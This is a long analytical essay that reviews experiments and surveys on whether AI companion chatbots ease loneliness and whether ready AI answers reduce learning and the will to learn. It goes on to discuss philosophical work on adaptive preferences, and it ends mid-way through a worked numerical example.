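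After one week and again after two, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, by about half a point on a five-point scale. If the chatbot had satisfied their wish for company, we would expect that wish to be weaker. The chatbot may have increased their wish for company or reminded them of what they lacked. But the difference had disappeared by day 21, and the researchers tested several measures at several times, so it may also have been due to chance.

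Participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better on the social health scale. A user's belief that a chatbot has improved their social life is therefore weak evidence that it has.

The results of the 28-day ChatGPT trial were less clear. Participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues first reported that people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those free to discuss anything. In the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), they detected no significant effect of the assigned topics or of using voice rather than text. They still found that people who chose to spend more time with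 the chatbot were lonelier and saw less of other people, but these people may have talked longer because they were lonely.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know how much it matters when a chatbot behaves as though it wants a relationship. Such a chatbot might joke, claim to have feelings, invent details about its life, or show a personal interest in the user. The researchers needed a way to increase or decrease this behaviour without changing anything else.

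A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and works on those. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that shifts the model's numbers towards relationship-seeking behaviour. Adding the vector while the model writes makes the replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. Using half the vector halves the shift. Written instructions would be less precise, and a user could talk the model out of following them.

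The study used five versions of Llama 3.1, ranging in warmth from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). In a preliminary test, 297 people confirmed that the replies grew steadily warmer as the setting increased and stayed about equally coherent.

In the four-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned each participant one version of the chatbot to talk to for five to ten minutes a day. They also randomly assigned whether participants discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference. The people who had only one conversation answered questions a month later. The two trials had 3,534 participants in total.

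After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the cold ones. People never found the warm versions significantly more helpful. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot later.

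People found the version with warmth set to +0.5 the most engaging and became most attached to it, whereas the warmest version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues also measured 100 existing models and placed the typical 2025 release at about +0.28, not far below the level that had the strongest effect.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people can want something they don't enjoy. Someone may keep scrolling through their phone an hour after they stopped enjoying it. In addiction the gap can be so wide that people pursue a drug that gives them little pleasure and does them serious harm.

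Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people rated the chatbot, and wanting mainly by separation distress, or how sad people felt when conversations ended. Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version also scored 5.83 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial intentions. Discussing emotional matters rather than politics raised that intention by 7.5 points. In the single-conversation trial, neither effect was detectable a month later.

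Participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. In the month-long trial, 44% did, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to a chatbot only once.

These averages don't quite establish that people wanted the chatbot more as they liked it less. The warm versions were still slightly more engaging on the last day, which could partly explain the greater desire for more. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. And it is normal in human relationships for excitement to fade while attachment grows.

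Kirk and colleagues answer that in a good relationship people also come to feel better understood. In the trial, that feeling declined for everybody, and faster with the warm versions. This is a good reply, although understanding has little time to develop in a month of short conversations.

Individual results give stronger support. Over the month, liking and wanting both increased in 45% of participants, while 23% came to want the chatbot more even as they liked it less. Some people would show the second pattern by chance because ratings fluctuate, but random assignment allows a fairer comparison. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed that pattern. The figure was one in 11 for people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. The effect therefore seems real but limited to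 a minority.

Talking to a warm version improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank with repetition. After four weeks, emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and social health (loneliness and connection with others) did not differ measurably between the two versions. The estimates were precise enough to make a difference of more than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely.

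People who discussed emotional matters with the chatbot ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but the emotional conversations didn't necessarily do harm. People who discussed emotional matters were no worse off than those who had talked to the chatbot once, while people who discussed politics were better off. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something more useful, but they hadn't randomly assigned people to one trial or the other.

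This is close to what premise 1 predicts, since participants felt pleasure after each conversation but did not gain what company is supposed to provide. But they were a cross-section of British adults, many of whom presumably had enough company already and so had little loneliness to reduce.

### A year of use that people chose

Nobody has randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot for a year. The longer studies follow people who chose how much to use one.

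Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months after that. But the survey measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

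The researchers also asked about events such as moving house or a breakup, which might have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use. These events did not predict more chatbot use (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Something they didn't ask about could still have caused both.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025). Heavier use in general went with higher well-being, but people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use them for companionship. If chatbots made up for a lack of friends, the link between having few friends and low well-being should have been weaker among people who used the chatbots for company,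 but the researchers found no evidence that it was.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on a survey that questioned each person only once. Unhappiness may therefore have led people to seek companionship from a chatbot, rather than the chatbot making them unhappy. The headline goes further than such a survey can support.

In their year-long follow-up of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues also found that continued heavy use went with very slightly lower well-being. A person one standard deviation above average in early use would be expected to score only 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through continued use. Once the researchers accounted for time spent with others in person, they found no significant link between chatbot use and well-being. We would expect this if chatbots harm people by replacing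 company, but the same pattern could appear if people saw few others for unrelated reasons.

Of the 439 established users who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using the chatbots altogether.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Use | When researchers measured the outcome | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Assigned, one day or one week | Just after a conversation | Before it, or people without a chatbot | Less lonely |
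| Li and colleagues | Assigned, two weeks | The day after the two weeks | Texting a student, or a journal | No less lonely than with a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Assigned, three weeks | Every week | Word games | No difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Assigned, four weeks | After the four weeks | Colder versions | No difference |
| Folk and Dunn | Chosen, one year | Every four months | The same people at other times | More isolated on one measure, no change on another |

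Much of the disagreement comes from when people were asked how they felt. De Freitas and colleagues asked within minutes of a conversation, and people felt better. The students who talked to Sam also felt better, but when Li and colleagues measured their loneliness at the end of the fortnight, it hadn't fallen. Both results can be true of Ben, who feels less alone at bedtime but is as lonely as before when he wakes up.

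How well a chatbot does also depends on what it is compared with. Talking to one for 15 minutes is much better than doing nothing and about as good as talking to a stranger. Over two weeks, the stranger does better, perhaps because a stranger can become an acquaintance.

In the trials, people assigned to use a chatbot did not become measurably lonelier than the comparison groups. Heavy use is linked to loneliness mainly when people choose it, and one likely reason is that lonely people choose it more. But the trials may understate the harm, because a participant can put the phone away after ten minutes, whereas a user in one interview study went from talking two hours a day to talking from morning until she fell asleep. They may also understate the benefit, since people who want to talk to an AI seem to get more out of it.

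Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a plain, assigned chatbot once a week. By the third week, their views of it had moved significantly towards their views of the companions they had picked themselves. Experiments with assigned chatbots may therefore be a reasonable guide to how people who already have companions respond, but they are a less certain guide to how somebody who never wanted one would.

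### How users describe replacement

For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 young people with current or past romantic relationships with an AI. One woman said that after talking to her companion, "I feel like I got my socialization for the day", without having bothered anybody. That kind of relief could remove the drive to see people. She also said she had become more patient with others but found it harder to comfort them, because she had grown used to conversations in which only her feelings mattered.

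Some participants described losing interest in human partners. One said talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. A man who used Grok as his standard of a perfect partner said he now noticed people's faults immediately. Another woman, who had never been in a relationship before, said nobody she knew came close to her companion. She thought she could accept a marriage without love if her family arranged one, because she had already had an ideal relationship. She comes closest to an aspirant who stops early, since she was ready to give up on love with a person before trying it.

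Seven of the 16 had broken up with their companions, and five of those went back. The woman who could accept a loveless marriage couldn't stay away for more than a few days, and compared the experience to taking drugs. A man who had stopped out of shame returned because he was lonely without his companion. His account doesn't require a gap between wanting the companion and liking it, because the companion relieved his loneliness and the loneliness came back when he stopped.

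Others moved on when their lives improved. A woman who had started using the app after a breakup deleted it about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. For another, the companion was first a substitute for friends and then a complement. During her exams she gave up calls with her friends to text it every night. When she started college she made many good friends, and she credited the companion's encouragement with giving her the confidence to approach people.

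Chen and Hiniker recruited participants partly through online communities for AI companions, and ten of the 16 were still in a relationship with a companion, so we can't tell how common any of these experiences are. The participants also couldn't know how they would have spent the same months without a companion. But the interviews establish that some users experience replacement themselves, so it isn't only a fear held by outsiders.

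### People with nobody else to talk to

Suppose a housebound widower has outlived his friends and nobody is visiting this evening, so he can talk to a chatbot or to no one. The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues clearly favours the chatbot for easing loneliness. If the relief is gone by morning, he can have it again tomorrow, and the chatbot doesn't replace a friendship he could otherwise have had.

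The trials also provide the least evidence about users like him, because none of them recruited people for having nobody. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student experiment, told UBC Psychology that students have many chances to meet people, and that AI companions could be valuable for those who are more isolated, such as elderly adults. The Stanford survey found no sign that chatbots compensate for a small social circle, but it surveyed people at only one moment, so it can't rule that out.

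People with family and friends can still lack somebody to confide in. One man interviewed by Chen and Hiniker had an abusive mother and a reserved stepfather, and there were family matters he couldn't tell his friends. An autistic man saw a therapist twice a week and, at his family's suggestion, used his companion to get through meltdowns between sessions. The companion added to his care without replacing any of it. Another man gave up both his medication and his therapy, which is more troubling, even though he was pleased with the result. Chen and Hiniker note that patients should usually make such decisions with their therapists.

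Ben also has nobody to see tonight, but his situation can change. On any one night the chatbot is better than an empty flat. If he decides one night at a time, he may choose it every time and never go to the climbing club for the few weeks it would take to make a friend there. The widower has no such club to miss, but an assistant told only about tonight would have trouble telling the two men apart.

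Sometimes people have no company because nobody has arranged any. De Freitas and colleagues cite a programme in which trained callers phoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and loneliness fell over four weeks. Researchers had also randomly picked the texting partners of the students who became less lonely. In a fair test, researchers would give some isolated people a chatbot, some a regular caller and some neither for at least several months, then ask how lonely they felt on days when they had talked to no one.

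## Whether ready answers reduce learning and the will to learn

Learning is easier to test than loneliness, because a researcher can take the assistant away and set an exam. Suppose that Ana, after a year of reading an assistant's summaries, sits down alone with a hard chapter. She may know less, and so understand less of it than she would have a year earlier. She may be able to follow it but make less effort and give up after two pages. Or she may be able to read it, and willing to if her reading group insisted, but have less desire to learn and no longer care what it says.

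Exams mainly measure how much people have learned, so a high or low score doesn't show whether someone still wants to learn. A lasting drop in effort counts as a loss of the will to learn. Lack of practice could cause that loss, but researchers have to measure it separately from learning.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the research in November 2026. They judged that 52 of the 1,686 papers on AI in education in their repository gave strong evidence about cause and effect. Most of the 52 measured knowledge or performance.

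### Practising with the answers to hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Türkiye. During four maths sessions, some students practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%. But in an exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised with no AI.

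PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students using the ordinary chatbot simply asked for the answer, and that the answer was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may therefore have come from students copying wrong answers, which a better model wouldn't give.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, removed that problem by giving GPT-5 the correct solutions in advance. In their first experiment, adults recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had the assistant for the first 12 and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with more people and a better design, and the third used reading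 comprehension questions. The three experiments recruited 1,222 people.

| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could meet that threshold by copying from the assistant. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six but was still statistically significant.

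The people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Those who copied answers missed that practice, so these results don't show that the assistant damaged an ability people already had. Liu and colleagues tested everyone straight away, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

An experiment by Barcaui, which Walker and colleagues summarise, tested students after a longer delay. Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT, and those who used it scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But they had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, so the shorter study time alone may explain their lower scores.

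Ready answers can also reduce what adults learn at work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code.

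The programmers with AI took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of those with AI spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant. People who had it write code and then worked to understand the code scored 86% on the quiz. Those who asked only about concepts scored 65%, and those who asked for explanations along with the code scored 68%. People who followed the other three patterns, which included handing over the whole task, scored between 24% and 39%. But only 26 people had the assistant, so each pattern describes only a few programmers. Those who asked for explanations may also have been more curious to begin with.

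### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues used skipped problems to measure persistence. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on accuracy, so a skip usually meant the person preferred not to try. People who had lost the assistant skipped more often in the first experiment and in the reading experiment. In the larger fractions experiment, the difference was three points and was not statistically significant.

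Liu and colleagues then looked at how people in that experiment had used the assistant. About 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% hadn't used it. Those who had asked for answers went on to skip 13% of problems and solve 65%. Those who had asked for hints skipped 5% and solved 76%, close to the results of the group that never had AI.

Asking for answers may not have caused people to give up. The groups performed about equally well before the assistant appeared, but people chose for themselves how to use it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not be causal. In their data, people who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% of those who never had it. Ignoring the assistant wouldn't have improved their skill at fractions, so they were probably abler or more motivated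 in some way that the three easy questions asked beforehand didn't detect. Similarly, people who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

Skipping a problem is also an imperfect measure of willingness to try. People who missed the practice will find the next problem harder, so they may skip it even if they are as persistent as ever. Researchers could test this by giving people a puzzle that the earlier practice doesn't help with. If those who missed the practice still gave up sooner, lack of practice couldn't be the explanation.

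Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which persistence might fall. After watching an assistant solve problems in seconds, people may find their own pace unbearably slow. Or they may not know what they can do because they have never worked alone. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Some participants may have given up just because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool. The comparison group in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but theirs contained only solutions they had already seen.

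### Homework before and after ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects outside the laboratory, using ten years of records from ALEKS, a commercial maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

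Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9% in middle school, and the researchers detected no change among the youngest pupils, in Grade 5. On a separate placement test, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised. If they had become quicker at maths, they should have sped up under supervision too.

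The researchers also examined whether students remembered the material. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who would once have had a 70% chance of answering correctly, that means a chance of about 64%. The estimate is very uncertain, and the odds could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

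Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use is the only explanation they can identify that fits the whole pattern. It is the obvious explanation for the rise in unsupervised tests, but the fall under supervision could have another cause. For example, if students had become worse at reading, they would have struggled more with word problems than with graphs. Nobody observed the students using AI, and the homework and test records came from different groups of students. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

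According to the timing records, students spent less time on homework when a shortcut was available, but under supervision they spent as long on word problems as before. That looks more like a response to convenience than a general unwillingness to work. However, a placement test can determine which course a student takes, so a student might try hard on one even if they would no longer do so out of interest.

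### Whether a summary sends people to the original

Unlike someone who copies an answer, Ana does learn something from her summary. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested how much people learn this way in seven experiments published in 2025. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to research how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and wrote shorter, less original advice.

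ChatGPT might have given people less information, so in their second experiment, with 1,979 people, Melumad and Yun presented the same information either as linked websites or as a summary. In the third, everyone used Google, but some saw its ordinary results and others its AI summary. People who read summaries still ended up with shallower knowledge, so the difference seems to come partly from having the material put together for them.

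"Shallower" is a judgement based on what people reported and the advice they wrote, not on a test of what they had learned. The participants were also paid to write the advice, and at least in the early experiments, no real friend needed it. Someone who wants only three tips on tomatoes may sensibly stop reading once they have them.

Another experiment is closer to Ana's decision about whether to go back to the book. About 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and only about one in four clicked on any of the links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. In Gizmodo's *Learning with AI falls short compared to old fashioned web search*, Melumad writes that people who had received a summary weren't motivated to look further. This could be because the summary reduced their curiosity or because they were never very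 curious about the topic.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether AI summaries keep people from visiting the original sources. They had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid the AI summaries in Google's results and moved everything else up. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't. The summaries therefore reduced visits to other sites by 38%. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their searches.

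In many of those searches, people needed only a result. Someone who wants a shop's opening hours, for example, loses nothing by not visiting its website. Agarwal and Sen's averages don't separate such searches from attempts to understand something, but their experiment does test what happens when the substitute is taken away. Google had introduced these summaries in 2024, and when the extension hid them, people opened many more pages. They may click less than they did before 2024, but they were still willing to visit a source.

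Fewer clicks on search results also don't necessarily mean people explore less. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether chatbots replace browsing or change how people find things to read.

A chatbot can take the place of careful reading even when people have the original in front of them. In an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues, summarised by Walker and colleagues, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages by taking notes, using a chatbot, or doing both. Pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. But pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. This is the pattern premise 1 describes, where people are pleased with the help but further from their aim. The good results for pupils who did both suggest that Ana could keep her summaries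 if she also took notes.

Some designs give people a reason to read. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people highlighted source texts before writing with an AI. When the AI used their highlights to personalise its help, they read for an average of 570 seconds, compared with 393 when it didn't, and they found the reading no more effortful. But the researchers call this extra engagement superficial, and personalisation also made people feel less ownership of what they wrote.

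### Help that leaves the work to the learner

Good teachers often give scaffolding, which is help that leaves learners to do the part of the work they learn from. In the Turkish experiment, the chatbot designed to protect learning gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice sessions than those without AI, and Bastani and colleagues found that it largely avoided the harm the ordinary chatbot had done. But KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that these students did no better on the exam than those who had practised alone. A student who judged the tutor by the practice sessions would have greatly overestimated how much it helped them learn.

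Other experiments have found learning gains. Walker and colleagues describe one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more immediately and a week later, and the gains lasted better among students who had used AI for explanations than among those who had used it to draft their essays. In a trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, those who used Google's Guided Learning in half their maths lessons for eight weeks gained about a quarter of a standard deviation more than those taught as usual. The Guided Learning pupils also worked in pairs and had class discussions, so the chatbot may not account for all of the gain.

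Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations on a maths platform, in a trial with 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8. Pupils who had the tutor completed fewer questions than those without it and did no better overall on a later test. Reading hints takes time that pupils could have spent on another problem.

In an experiment, Cao and colleagues gave 199 college students feedback from GPT-5, either as an immediate answer with an explanation or as encouragement and hints that led up to the answer. Students who got hints felt more independent and reported more mental effort, but they scored lower on the final test than those who got the answer immediately.

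This may differ from the Turkish results because Cao's answers came as feedback on students' work, while many of the Turkish students asked for the answer instead of doing the work. The people without AI in Liu and colleagues' experiments also saw full solutions after making mistakes, and they did well. But two other experiments in the Stanford review don't fit this explanation well. One required students to make an attempt before using AI, and the other compared offering help early with waiting until students asked. Neither the required attempt nor the timing of help had a significant effect on learning. Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which features of a tutor matter most.

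An average can also hide opposite effects. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) studied students learning to program. According to the Stanford review, access to a chatbot had no overall effect on learning, because students covered more topics but understood them less well. Chatbot access also widened the gap between students with and without prior programming knowledge. Ana might likewise finish more books in her year of summaries but understand fewer of them.

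Scaffolding may also help students regulate their own learning, which is an important part of trying. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* examined an AI mentoring system for disadvantaged students that withheld answers and prompted them to think about their strategy. The researchers concluded that this kind of design can help, but they call for longer follow-up to see whether the effect lasts.

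### How little is known about wanting to learn

Very few experiments have directly measured whether AI changes people's wish to learn. Walker and colleagues' short summaries of the 52 papers list interest in the subject as an outcome only once and never mention curiosity or an intention to keep studying.

Fütterer and colleagues ran the one experiment that lists interest as an outcome, with 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9. Adding prompts about the usefulness of the subject, or about study strategies, did not significantly change pupils' interest compared with standard ChatGPT. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't test whether using one raises or lowers interest.

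Several other studies measured related outcomes, with mostly encouraging results. In an experiment with 459 German students, Meyer and colleagues found that AI feedback on an essay increased motivation for the task, compared with no feedback. Becker and colleagues found that ninth-graders enjoyed a physics problem more with a chatbot than with a page of a digital textbook, but prewritten hints had a similar benefit. In a study by Kao and colleagues, Taiwanese students who used a version of ChatGPT that asked Socratic questions became more engaged and more confident than students who got feedback from classmates.

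*The calculator analogy* reports that four meta-analyses from 2025, each combining many studies, also found moderate positive effects on motivation. One found that effects on students' autonomy were smaller and more fragile. The paper treats all these findings as provisional because the studies vary widely and none has yet followed students for long.

The clearest fall in motivation came from an experiment that gave AI to teachers, not students. Sungu and colleagues gave Turkish teachers a chatbot for a semester, and the teachers' students became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told the students about the chatbot. The teachers mostly used it to produce teaching materials, which they barely revised. Perhaps the lessons became duller, but the experiment didn't establish why motivation fell. It is not evidence that getting ready answers makes students want to learn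 less.

Most of the encouraging results concern how people felt about a task while they had help. To measure the will to learn, researchers would have to watch what people chose to do once the help had gone. They could leave students alone for half an hour with a book on the topic, a phone and no assignment, much as Nowlis waited to see who would pick up the wheel. Exam attendance is a rough measure, because students take exams to get a degree whether or not they care about the subject. In an experiment with 28,833 students on an online economics course in Türkiye, personalised AI messages made students slightly more likely to take the final exam, but did not raise their scores.

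So premise 2 has reasonable support in Ana's case if it means ready answers can leave her less practised, and weaker support if it means they make her give up sooner. Hardly anybody has tested whether ready answers make learners less interested.

### Skills that may not be worth learning

Knowing less is not always a loss. People who use calculators may be worse at long division than their grandparents, and few of them mind. If people will always have an assistant to add fractions or write code, an experimenter who tests them without it may be measuring a skill that nobody will need.

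Shen and Tamkin accept part of this objection. They left code writing out of their quiz, partly because a quick search or AI query can fix syntax errors. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need these to notice when AI-written code is wrong. This is a good reason for some people to keep those skills, but how good depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. The Turkish students' assistant was wrong about half the time, so they badly needed to be able to check it. As assistants become more reliable, fewer people will need to check any particular kind of work.

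Liu and colleagues reply differently, arguing that children need fractions to learn algebra later, even if a calculator could do the fractions. That is plausible, but their participants were adults, most of whom had presumably finished with algebra. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) usefully distinguishes people who are still forming a skill from people who are using one they already have. It argues that beginners form a skill partly by working through the difficult parts of a task, so an assistant that removes the effort may also remove the learning. The same person can be in both positions. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been programming for at least seven years, but all of the participants were beginners at Trio.

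Experts may lose skills too. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose early on but whose expertise gradually eroded. That loss matters only if patients will still need those specialists to judge cases without AI.

The objection works best when someone needs only a result. A programmer who learns Trio just to finish one program loses little by forgetting it the next day. The objection doesn't work for Ana, who wants to understand the book herself. Beginners who don't yet know what they want a skill for fall in between. A student who has an assistant fix every error may be right that she will never need to debug a program herself. But she might have come to enjoy debugging, and she hasn't done enough of it to know.

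## When a changed preference is a loss

People's wants change all the time, often for the better. Teenagers who found museums dull grow into adults who visit them on holiday, and new parents stop caring about nightclubs without feeling they have lost anything. So Ben isn't necessarily worse off if a year with a chatbot has left him less interested in friends. Premise 3 needs a standard that makes the change a loss and that Ben has some reason to accept. His contentment at the end of the year is a doubtful standard, because whatever changed his wants may also have made him content.

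### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, to question whether satisfying people's wants is a good measure of justice. The fox would have no complaint if somebody kept him away from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster calls preferences "adaptive" when people have adjusted them in this way to what is possible.

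In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains why the economist Amartya Sen thought this mattered for poverty. Someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter may still report being satisfied because they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". A government that looked only at satisfaction would conclude that this person needed no help.

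In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but something women have to put up with. She eventually left, formed firm views about her bodily integrity, and began helping other battered women report their cases to the police. Hardly anyone would call this great change in her attitude a loss.

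Adapting can also be sensible. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would dismiss adaptive preferences altogether. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers have written off as sour grapes are fully rational. A runner with a ruined knee who learns to love swimming isn't fooling herself. Elster allowed for such cases by distinguishing sour grapes from "character planning", in which people who know their limits deliberately cultivate wants they can satisfy.

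Both processes fit people's wants to their options, so it is hard to say why only one is bad. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) considers whether the problem is that the fox's preference changed unconsciously, but people don't consciously decide to feel hungry or sleepy either. Another suggestion is that character planners let their second-order desires govern their other desires. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who was brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't feel that way. Her reluctance seems to express her autonomy better than her wish to be obedient does.

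Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve "covert influence", meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly keep thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach. The runner, by contrast, can know why she took up swimming and still love it.

### When the grapes are still within reach

Ben is like the fox in that his preference may have changed for reasons unrelated to the merits of what he gave up. But the fox lost an option, while Ben gained one and can still go to the climbing club, which meets every week. Robeyns explains that on Elster's account people adapt to escape the pain of wanting something they can't have. Ben had no such pain, so his change looks freer than the fox's. The remedy is also less obvious, because Sen's hungry person needs food, whereas Ben already has the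 opportunity and isn't using it.

The difference may shrink with time. If Ben gets so out of practice that he can no longer face an evening with strangers, he will hardly be able to make friends, and he may decide that people in this city are dull anyway. That would be sour grapes, and his evenings with the chatbot would have led to it.

The housebound widower is closer to the fox from the start. If he says that a chatbot is all the company he needs, he may be making the best of things in a way Bruckner would defend. But a council that cancelled a visiting scheme because of what he said would make the mistake Sen warned about.

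The philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences without requiring that an option has closed. As Robeyns reports it, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions bad for that flourishing, and if we don't think the person would have formed it under better ones. Ben's preference might qualify if living without friends is inconsistent with basic flourishing and a lonely move to a new city counts as bad conditions. Ana's wouldn't, because plenty of people flourish without reading difficult books. If she has lost something, we need another standard to explain why.

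### Ten weeks of Ben's life

Suppose Ben values a week of friendship at 8 and a week of chatbot company at 3, on a new, invented scale. After four weeks of using the chatbot, he would value friendship at 4 and the chatbot at 7. He has ten weeks to spend. If he looks for friends, he has their company for seven weeks and no company for the other three, and his preferences stay the same. If he uses the chatbot, he has its company for all ten.

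| Values used to judge | Seeking friends | Using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| His original values | 7 × 8 = 56 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| His values at each moment | 7 × 8 = 56 | (4 × 3) + (6 × 7) = 54 |
| His values at the end | 7 × 8 = 56 | 10 × 7 = 70 |

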